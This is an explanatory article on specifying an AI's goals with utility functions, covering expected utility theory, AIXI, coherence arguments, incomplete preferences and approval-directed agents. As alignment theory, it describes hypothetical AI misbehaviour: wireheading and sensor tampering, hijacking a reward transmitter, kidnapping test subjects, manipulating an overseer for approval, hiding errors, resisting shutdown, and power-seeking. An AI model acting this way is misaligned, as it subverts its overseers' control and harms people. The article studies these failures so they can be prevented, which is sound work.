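# Specifying the goals of a general intelligence with utility functions, including agents that simulate humans

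## Utility functions and the agents that maximise them

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how people choose when they are unsure of the results. AI safety researchers use them to specify what a general intelligence, a system that can achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, should pursue. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that this ability does not limit what the system's goal can be. Someone therefore has to supply the goal. A very capable machine with the goal of maximising the number of paperclips will make a great many paperclips, and its ability will not lead it to stop at a sensible number.

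An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person or a chess program. An agent faces a decision when it has two or more options. Each option leads to an outcome that depends on the state of the world. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson gives the example of a commuter who can drive or take the train. The states include how well the trains are running and how heavy the traffic is, and the outcomes include arriving on time and arriving late. A preference is a comparison between two options or outcomes in which the agent either ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. Some economists define preference as a tendency to choose, while most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains the choice.

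Ranking outcomes from worst to best is enough to assign them numbers, but those numbers show only the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates why this is not enough for choices under uncertainty. Take one pair of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, another with utilities 0 and 5, and an even chance of either outcome within each pair. The first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. If we relabel the 5 as 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second pair now has the higher average, 5. An agent that acts under uncertainty therefore needs utilities for which the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful, and the standard way to get them is from the agent's preferences between gambles.

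### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A lottery, in the technical sense, is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences between lotteries a utility function can represent. They used four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
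- Transitivity: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good, to the agent, as B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, it still does so after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

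Continuity is a stronger assumption than it may appear, because it rules out any outcome so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in exchange for a modest gain. Many people would say that no chance of death is worth ten dollars, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of being killed. Independence means that the agent compares two lotteries only by the parts that differ. All four axioms have critics, and whether a machine has to satisfy them is a separate question.

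The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

The proof constructs the utility function. It assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good to the agent as some lottery that yields the best outcome with probability q and the worst with probability 1 − q, and this q is the outcome's utility. By independence, the agent does not mind if each prize in a lottery is replaced with its matching best-or-worst lottery. The result is a single gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Its chance of the best outcome is the sum of each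 prize's probability times its q, which is the original lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers gambles with a greater chance of the best outcome, so it prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

As Stefánsson stresses, the utility in this construction is a numerical description of the agent's preferences, which the agent need not recognise. The designer of an artificial agent can instead write the function first and build a machine whose choices follow from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* allows for both approaches, because it defines utility so that the individual prefers, or should prefer, the consequence with the higher utility.

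### Three utilities and two actions

The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory shows the method with three holiday destinations. A traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. Let Amsterdam have a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. To find the utility of Bangkok, we offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds. If Cardiff is very unlikely, the traveller takes Bangkok, and if Cardiff is nearly certain, the traveller takes the lottery. Suppose the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Then Bangkok has the same utility as that lottery, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

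Now suppose the traveller can book in two ways. Waiting for a last-minute deal gives a 50% chance of Cardiff, a 20% chance of Bangkok and a 30% chance of Amsterdam. A package booked today gives an 80% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam.

Waiting: 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.65

Package: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.60

Waiting has the higher expected utility, so a traveller who satisfies the axioms waits. This result depends on how much the traveller likes Bangkok. If Bangkok's utility were above 5/6, the traveller would choose the package, even though the order of the three cities would be the same. Anyone who specifies a goal for a machine faces the same problem, because a utility function that ranks all outcomes correctly can still lead the machine to choose the wrong action if the differences in utility between outcomes are wrong.

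The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, which is three quarters of the way between them. The two bookings would then score 3.6 and 3.4, and waiting would still be the best choice. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant and adding another constant changes no preferences, much as switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit changes no temperatures. A utility of zero therefore has no meaning by itself, and the utilities of two people have no common unit. One traveller may love Cardiff and another may merely dislike it less than the other two cities, even though both give identical answers to every question about lotteries. A designer who wants a machine to serve many people needs a further assumption before adding their utilities together.

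### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Outside games of chance, an agent has to rely on its own estimates, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theorem to cover this. He gave axioms under which an agent's preferences determine both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities that represent its beliefs. His result does not specify what the agent should believe before it has any evidence. This matters for a general intelligence, which may have to learn about environments its designers never imagined.

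Theorists usually use a simplicity prior, an idea that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The measure of simplicity is program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of symbols, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of "01" repeated five hundred times has a thousand symbols, but a one-line program can print it. A record of a thousand coin tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than the record itself. A simplicity prior treats each hypothesis as a program that would generate the agent's observations, and halves its starting weight for every extra bit of length.

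Suppose an agent has observed 01010101. One program prints "01" forever and is, say, 20 bits long. Another prints "01" four times and then only 1s, and is 30 bits long. Both fit the data. Their weights are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, so the agent considers the shorter one 1,024 times as likely and expects a 0 next. If a 1 arrives instead, the agent rules out the shorter program and assigns a higher probability to the longer one.

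Two complications with this prior recur in attempts to define a goal mathematically. First, program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a translator between the languages, but that amount can exceed the differences in length between the hypotheses being compared. Second, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so a real system could only approximate the prior.

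### Utility, reward and loss

AIXI, the best-known theoretical agent built on a simplicity prior, maximises reward rather than a utility function over outcomes. The reward is a number that it receives from outside along with its other observations. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to general utility functions, partly because an agent driven by reward would arguably seek power even at the expense of its creators, whatever rewards they chose to give.

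Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the two sorts of agent side by side. Write P(s | a) for the probability that action a leads to state s of the world, and P(r | s) for the probability that the agent receives reward r in that state. The value of an action is then

for a reward maximiser: the sum over s and r of P(s | a) · P(r | s) · r

for a utility maximiser: the sum over s of P(s | a) · u(s)

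The second formula does not contain the reward r. In their example, an agent plays chess for a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Suppose it wins 70% of games by playing properly and loses the rest. Proper play then gives a reward maximiser an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the agent can also tamper with its sensor so that the reading is always 1, tampering gives a reward of 1, and a reward maximiser clever enough to find this option will take it. Researchers call this wireheading. Tampering does not help a utility maximiser with u = 1 on winning boards and −1 on losing ones, because it does not change the board. If tampering also forfeits the game, its utility is −1, so the agent plays chess.

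The drawback of a utility maximiser is that a utility function is harder to provide than a reward. Someone can give rewards just by watching the agent and scoring it, but a utility function has to exist in advance and apply to the agent's own internal description of the world. If the agent is a neural network, even the people who built it may not understand that description. Winning at chess has an exact definition, but Everitt and Hutter observe that writing a utility function by hand may be very difficult for a goal like making humans happy.

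A training loss is different from a utility function. It is a number that a training procedure computes to adjust a model, and lower is better. Wyeth and Hutter note that most of the training of today's leading AI systems consists of next-token prediction, in which the model assigns probabilities to the next word or fragment of a text. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the fragment that came next. A low loss is therefore evidence that the model predicts text well, but it doesn't show what the model would pursue if used as an agent, because the finished model need not represent or compute anything that corresponds to the loss.

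Reinforcement learning, the family of methods in which reward drives learning, makes this distinction somewhat less clear. When developers train a language model this way, they use rewards much as they use a loss, to adjust the model's parameters. After training, the model may never receive a reward again. It is therefore not automatically a reward maximiser in the sense of the formula above, and its goals can't be read off the reward any more than they could be read off the loss.

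### The value specification problem

The value specification problem is how to state a goal so that an agent that pursues it fully does what its designers want. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, introduces it with a superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer by discovering a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. This wording is more careful than "cure cancer" because it rules out killing the patient, but it still allows the system to steal resources, cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories, or kidnap people as test subjects.

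A simple expected utility calculation shows why such omissions matter. Let the utility be 1 if the system finds the cure and 0 if it does not. Suppose a research programme has a 90% chance of success with volunteers and a 95% chance with kidnapped subjects. The expected utilities are 0.90 and 0.95, so the agent chooses kidnapping, without malice and without misreading the instruction. The designers care about consent, but the utility function does not include it, so any increase in the probability of a cure outweighs it.

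Soares grants that a superintelligent machine might understand what its designers meant, but argues that understanding an intention does not guarantee acting on it. He offers human beings as evidence. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, yet people who learn this do not give up contraception. A machine acts as programmed, so its designers must build it to pursue their intentions as well as to understand them.

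The thought experiment shows that a goal can sound complete and still permit things that nobody wanted. It concerns an agent that maximises a fixed function with great skill, and it gives no estimate of how likely anyone is to build one. Soares also thinks that a longer list of prohibitions will not fix the problem, because human values have many dimensions and do not follow from any simple formula. A function that captures what people care about would need a very long program, unlike the short one needed to count paperclips.

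### Three ways to build an agent on a human

If nobody can write out the utility function, designers might use a human in its place. A human-simulating agent is one whose goal or behaviour depends on what a modelled human would think, want or do. The term covers three designs that behave quite differently.

In one design, the agent maximises the score that a simulated human would give the outcome. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, defines the utility of a possible world as how good the author would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Nobody needs to know this judgement in advance, because the agent estimates it and then looks for the action with the highest expected utility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls defining a goal through such a process indirect normativity, and Christiano (2012) worked out a version in detail in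 *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Christiano thought his version was the first precise statement of a goal that would not obviously end terribly if an agent pursued it without restriction, though he did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Another design is the value learner, an agent that infers a human's utility function and maximises it. The agent starts out uncertain which function is right and treats its observations as evidence. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the ambitious form, which is to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour. The reason to learn the function is that even small errors in a handwritten specification can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at using data to find the right hypothesis among a vast number.

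The remaining design is the imitator, which needs no utility function and acts as a particular human, or humans in general, would. A language model trained only to predict human text loosely approximates an imitator, since it continues a document roughly as the people who write such documents would.

Suppose each design is based on the same doctor, Maria, and has to spend a budget for cancer research. The agent that maximises her simulated verdict looks for the plan whose results she would rate highest after long reflection. It may choose a plan that she would never have thought of and would find baffling today. The value learner infers Maria's values from her past decisions. If she tended to fund her friends, it has to work out whether loyalty is one of her values or a lapse from them, and it then uses all its ability to pursue whatever values it has inferred. The imitator writes the memo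 that Maria would have written, including any favouritism towards her friends. It can achieve about as much as she could, which is a safeguard but also limits its usefulness.

### The order of decisions

Anyone specifying the goal of a general intelligence must first decide whether to use a utility function at all. If so, they must then decide whether the function should be about the reward the agent receives, its observations more broadly, or the state of the world outside it. The chess player's tampering shows how much this second choice matters. A function about the world also needs an ontology, the set of things and states the agent uses to describe the world, and the goal must still make sense if that description changes.

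Everitt and Hutter compare what the designer has to provide in each case. A reward maximiser needs no utility function from its designer, only someone to give out the rewards. A utility maximiser needs the whole function. A value learner needs a rule for using observations to judge which function is right, and the designer can also make mistakes in specifying this rule. A designer who defers to a simulated human must choose the person, identify them in terms a machine can use, and specify which of their thoughts or actions count. An imitator needs no utility function, but its designer has to ask what the copy itself would go on to pursue.

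## Deciding whether the goal should be a utility function

A general intelligence can have a goal without a utility function. Its designers might rank some outcomes and leave others unranked, or have the machine pick whichever action a particular person would approve of. The usual reason for insisting on a utility function is that an agent without one will sometimes make choices that are certain to leave it worse off. Researchers call this a coherence argument and usually illustrate it with the money pump.

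### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay one unit of money for each swap. It starts with A and 100 units. It pays a trader one unit to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. It now has A and 97 units. After 33 rounds of these three swaps, it has A and one unit.

No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), which together make u(A) greater than itself. The agent is also worse off by its own standards, since it prefers A and 100 units to A and 97, and could have kept all 100 units by refusing every trade. Decision theorists call its strategy dominated, meaning that some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

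The example is an argument only against cyclic preferences. Cycles violate transitivity, one of the four axioms in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid guaranteed losses would require similar arguments for completeness, continuity and independence.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) examined the theorems that AI safety researchers had cited for this conclusion and found that none of them establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to utility functions, and neither involves trades or losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published arguments for all four axioms, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points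 out that he uses completeness to derive the other three.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes a further weakness in the argument for continuity. An agent that will not accept any risk of a terrible outcome, however small, will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or a far smaller one. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it has not suffered a certain loss, though the payment may look foolish.

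### Incomplete preferences

EJT argues that an agent who has to choose between two options may neither prefer one nor be indifferent, which violates completeness. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. An indifferent person would take the egg with the dollar, just as someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars would take the one that gained an eleventh. A lack of preference that a small bonus doesn't settle is called a preferential gap. A utility function can't represent such a gap, because if the album had the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, the dollar would be worth nothing.

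An agent with preferential gaps seems vulnerable to a different kind of money pump. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A⁻ the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has a gap between A and B and another between A⁻ and B.

1. The agent holds A, and a trader offers B for it. The agent does not prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers A⁻ for B. The agent does not prefer B to A⁻, so it may accept again.

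If it accepts both times, it has given up a dollar for nothing. But its preferences did not require it to accept either offer. EJT proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A then refuses A⁻ and keeps the album. It can do this without preferring the album to the bare egg, so it acts against none of its preferences. To prove that this holds generally, EJT assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. An agent that lacks this foresight may do badly, but not necessarily because of its preferences.

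*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* extends the result to choices under uncertainty. Under its rule, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and discards any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. The paper also addresses the worry that an agent following such a rule will gradually settle all its comparisons and end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. It replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water and sets off towards one of them arbitrarily. Once the mule is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way at the start. For agents that meet options they had never conceived of, the paper proves, in the cases it analyses, that some gaps in their preferences never close, however many choices they face.

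The mule is less reassuring when the agent's behavior after choosing a plan matters, as it often does in the shutdown problem. The problem is to design a useful agent that neither prevents people from pressing its off switch nor tries to get them to press it. A gap between shutdown and carrying on could help because it can survive small advantages, whereas an agent that was indifferent between the two would have a reason to interfere as soon as carrying on became slightly better. But if the agent commits to a plan that involves carrying on, its designers need to know that it will still let them stop it.

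Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, solve the shutdown problem in their model by giving up continuity. They rank obeying a shutdown instruction above everything else, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading it. But an agent with an absolute priority will also sacrifice any amount of useful work to remove a tiny risk of violating that priority.

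They also show why completeness can cause trouble when a machine learns from people. Developers commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. Someone forced to choose may choose differently on different days. This inconsistency makes the person look irrational, which gives the machine less reason to defer to them.

### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

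Even if every departure from expected utility were exploitable, one would still have to show that advanced AI would not be exploitable. The argument is that being exploitable makes a system less competent, and developers will put enormous effort into making advanced AI competent. Bales thinks this effort will make AI less exploitable but doubts that it will remove exploitability entirely.

One of Bales's reasons is that successful institutions remain exploitable. Suppose a company's board has three members who rank three options from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board's preferences are cyclic even though each member's are transitive, so a trader could in principle keep charging the board to swap one option for another. Companies compete fiercely and still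 let their boards vote, presumably because nobody exploits them this way or because voting has other benefits. Bales also mentions findings that many nonhuman animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. Greater intelligence may bring more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent.

Bales then weighs the advantages of satisfying the axioms against the disadvantages. An agent gains nothing from immunity to trades that nobody will ever offer. Real swindlers mostly rely on lies, threats or better information, which work on expected utility maximisers too. Effort spent on satisfying the axioms could also have gone into, say, a better understanding of the stock market. Exact maximisation requires an impossible amount of computation if the agent describes the world in fine detail. *Math for AI safety* (2026) counts this as a serious drawback of the expected utility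 framework, which assumes that agents can search an exponentially large space of possible courses of events. Bales considers a weaker prediction plausible, namely that agents will approximate a maximiser, or behave like one only in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger.

The prediction that an AI will maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour until we say what kind of utility function we mean. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, following the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. For example, the agent that paid three units to get back to A perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those trades and 0 to every other history. We can construct a utility function in the same way for a robot that twitches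 at random.

Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that nobody expects a trained system to value going round in circles for its own sake. If developers reward a system for results, training will tend to remove behaviour that wastes resources without improving the results, so the system will come to resemble a maximiser of some function of outcomes. This seems right, but the conclusion now depends mostly on what developers reward and only a little on the money pump argument.

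### Do incoherent agents have a reason to reform?

The agent with cyclic preferences may not want to change them when it notices its losses. It made each trade because it considered the trade an improvement worth one unit, so by its own standards it paid for three improvements. It judges the sequence as a whole to be bad and every step to be good, and it isn't obvious why the first judgement should win.

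The agent also has to decide which preference to give up. If it reverses its preference for A over C, its later self will pay to swap A for C, which its present self regards as paying to be worse off. Bales uses a case like this to argue that an AI designing its successor might not want the successor to be coherent.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments bear on what advanced AI will be like. By goal-directed behaviour she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She claims that there is a force towards such behaviour, which is weaker than claiming that coherence logically implies it. Her claim is compatible with the point that any behaviour maximises something, since the force can exist even if some coherent agents have no recognisable goals. *Comment on Coherence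 arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly holds that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

The force of the argument for coherence is easiest to see in an agent that already cares about some outcome but has inconsistent preferences about the rest. If it wants to save lives and needs money to do so, then each unit of money it loses to a trader who exploits a cycle in its preferences leaves it less able to save them, so it has a reason to remove the cycle. An agent with no such fixed concern has no obvious reason to become more coherent, and outside pressure from training or competition would have to make it so.

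### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that a machine should not have a utility function if its decisions affect who lives, who suffers and who will exist. Examples include software that allocates doctors' time or controls weapons.

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. Simple utility functions do badly here. If we maximise total wellbeing, then for any population of very happy people, some far larger population with lives barely worth living is better. If we maximise average wellbeing, it can be better to add a few horribly tortured people than a large number of people who are almost as happy as everyone else. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that more sophisticated functions can't escape such results altogether.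 One of his theorems concerns four conditions, each of which most people would want to accept:

- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: raising the welfare of everyone who exists and adding people with positive welfare does not make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: given a group with high welfare, and enough people with low welfare alongside it, it would be at least as good if everyone had the same welfare, at a level just above the low one.
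- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations have the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

A made-up example shows how the four conditions conflict. The population in the quality condition is a million people at welfare 100. Raising them to 101 and adding an enormous crowd at welfare 1 makes things no worse, by dominance addition. If the crowd is large enough, having everyone at 2 is at least as good as that, by inequality aversion. Having everyone at 3 is better still, by egalitarian dominance. So the enormous population at 3 is better than the original million at 100. But the quality condition makes the original million at least as good as any population with such low welfare. No complete and transitive ranking can therefore satisfy all four conditions, and neither can a utility function, because every utility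 function produces such a ranking.

Eckersley thinks learning the function from people wouldn't help, because people have the same conflicting intuitions and the theorem applies to any complete ranking, including a learned one. Designers could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do, but he considers this irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which one to accept.

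He proposes making the objective uncertain and gives two ways to do it. One is a partial ordering, in which some pairs of outcomes are incomparable. He proves that incomparability must then replace the rankings required by at least two of the conditions. If it replaced only those required by the quality condition, the other three conditions would still imply that the population at 3 is better than the million at 100, so the two would be comparable.

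The alternative is to give each comparison a probability, such as 70% that one outcome is better. Suppose the machine gives each of the first three links in the example a 20% chance of being violated. The chance that at least one of them fails is then at most 60%, so there is at least a 40% chance that all three hold, in which case the quality condition fails. The best the machine can do is give each of the four conditions a 25% chance of being violated. In general, if a cycle has n + 1 steps, at least one condition must have a chance of at least 1/(n + 1) of being violated.

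An uncertain machine also needs a rule for acting. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a sufficient margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. But if the machine is 70% confident in one utility function and 30% in another, and simply maximises their weighted average, it is maximising a single utility function again. That average ranks every population, so Arrhenius's theorem applies to it. The uncertainty makes a lasting difference only if it sometimes leads the machine to hold back or ask for supervision.

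Eckersley conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents whose objectives are uncertain will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. The theorems show that a utility function must violate some widely shared intuition about populations, but not that a machine with a partial ordering would be safe. A machine that often waits for instructions may do harm by waiting.

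### Approval-directed agents

In Christiano's alternative, described in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur evaluates actions instead of outcomes. Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate any actions, since Arthur only predicts what he would say.

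In chess, for example, a goal-directed agent plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move that Hugh would rate most highly. Arthur's move may be worse, because he can only use ideas that look good to Hugh. Christiano hopes to reduce this handicap by letting the hypothetical Hugh think for hours, use powerful computers and assistants, or rate the small steps in Arthur's search instead of the final move. Earlier versions of Arthur could also help design more capable overseers for later versions.

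In return, Christiano expects mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly, but Hugh will probably notice. A machine with a slightly wrong utility function would have a reason to hide the error from him. Arthur can also accept corrections to his design whenever Hugh would approve of them, whereas a goal-directed agent would normally try to keep its current goal.

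Using approval still requires well-chosen numbers. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and any other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, waiting 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but waiting has 0.995, so Arthur waits. Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay, which is the sort of information a utility function contains.

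The main objection is that an agent that maximises approval has a reason to manipulate the person whose approval it seeks. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant imagined an AI that learns from a person shouting "Friendly!" at things it does. Torturing the person until they shout "Friendly!" would fit the training data.

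Christiano's answer depends on whose approval counts, and when. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* argues that if an agent tries to maximise a human's future rating, brainwashing the human is a good plan. If the present human evaluates the agent's plans instead, brainwashing gets a low score, because the present human objects to it. The essay compares the second agent to a person who admires someone honest and wants to be honest too. That person would not want to trick their hero into praising them, because while planning the trick they would imagine the hero being appalled by it.

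This removes the incentive only if the evaluation is sound. An agent that searches through enough proposals may find one that Hugh approves only because its description misleads him. No human can inspect the millions of plans that a capable agent considers, so the agent needs a learned model of Hugh. The essay leaves open what happens when the model's predictions differ from Hugh's judgments, and how someone who knows nothing about a new technology could judge plans for inventing it. Christiano himself notes that Arthur might pursue goals internally to predict Hugh well. He hopes that Arthur's internal steps could be approval-directed too, but regards this as an open question.

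### When a utility function is the better form

A utility function suits a goal whose parts the designers are able and willing to trade off against one another. In chess, a win is clearly better than a draw, and a draw is better than a loss. Many practical tasks also have acceptable exchange rates between their parts. If a system that schedules ambulances spends 1,000 units to save a minute in the north of a city but won't spend 100 to save a minute in the south, moving the money would save nine more minutes at no extra cost. This inconsistency does harm even if nobody exploits it, and a single utility function would remove it.

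The case for a utility function is also stronger when the machine must make many risky decisions without anyone to consult, because asking, waiting and picking at random then have serious drawbacks. It is stronger too when people want results they could not have recognised as good in advance, since an approval-directed agent gives up some of those results to allow oversight.

These advantages matter less when a mistake would be irreversible, when the designers disagree about basic comparisons, such as those in population ethics, or when an instruction such as an order to shut down must take priority over everything else. An ordinary utility function can give that order a very large weight, but a large enough gain elsewhere will still outweigh it. Designers who choose a utility function also have to restrict what it can depend on, because anything the machine might do is consistent with some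 utility function over whole histories.

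## Choosing what the utility function is about

Suppose someone wants a machine to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. The input to its utility function could be a score that a gardener sends every hour. It could be the history of everything the machine has perceived and done, including its thermometer readings. Or it could be the state of the greenhouse, as described by the machine's model of the world. While the machine is weak, all three will lead to much the same behaviour. A more capable machine could get a perfect score by taking over the gardener's transmitter, or perfect readings by sealing the thermometer in a small box that stays at 20 degrees. Neither action would increase the utility of a machine whose utility function depends on the air in the greenhouse, provided its model is right about the air.

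This protection makes the utility function harder to specify. The designer knows in advance which channels will carry scores and readings, but "the air in the greenhouse" has to refer to something inside a model that the machine may not have built yet and may later replace. Much of the theory of this choice starts from AIXI, because its definition is complete enough to show exactly what each input does.

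### AIXI's action rule

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version of its rule for choosing actions:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

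The last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The rule is easiest to read from right to left.

- ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, so 2^−ℓ(q) is the program's weight under the simplicity prior.
- U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The sum over q adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly these percepts in response to these actions. The earliest percepts in the sequence are the ones AIXI has already received, so a program that gets any of them wrong drops out. AIXI learns by this elimination.
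- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from the present cycle to cycle m, the last in the agent's fixed lifetime.
- Each Σ over a percept averages over what the agent might perceive next, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because AIXI will see each percept before it has to choose its next action.
- arg max returns the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and can press a left or a right button. Only two programs still fit its history. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. The other is 12 bits long and predicts 0 for left and 5 for right. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of 4 to 1. Left scores 4 × 1 = 4 and right scores 1 × 5 = 5, so AIXI presses right, even though it considers the 10-bit program four times as likely. If this were an earlier cycle and pressing right gave no reward, the 12-bit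 program would no longer fit the history, and AIXI would press left from then on.

Each program is a complete hypothesis about the world, including how the world produces rewards. But the rule uses a program only to predict percepts, and then adds up the rewards among them. Other events inside the program, such as plants dying in a simulated greenhouse, affect the choice of action only if they affect a later reward.

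Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call AIXI the strongest known theoretical upper bound for machine intelligence. No other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the simplicity prior, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. No program can carry out AIXI's rule exactly. Hutter describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but no one can tell when it has. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI isn't, so it can't represent itself as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory has addressed this limitation.

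### Utilities over histories

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function u over whole histories of actions and percepts, so the percepts no longer need to include a reward. For the greenhouse, u could count the hours in which the thermometer reads between 19 and 21 degrees, with later hours counting for less. This is mathematically difficult because some of AIXI's hypotheses describe histories that end after finitely many steps.

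A program may produce a hundred percepts and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI's mixture of hypotheses has to include them. Suppose that after some history, the programs give percept A a probability of 50% and percept B a probability of 30%, and the programs that hold the remaining 20% of the weight produce nothing. The predictions then add up to only 80%. A semimeasure is a system of predictions that allows such shortfalls, and the size of the shortfall after a history x is the semimeasure loss:

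L(x) = ν(x) − the sum of ν(xa) over every possible next symbol a

Here ν(x) is the probability that the history begins with x. When the goal is to collect rewards, the missing probability causes no trouble, because a history that ends earns no further reward. A general utility function needs a rule for histories that end, and the rule depends on what the missing probability means.

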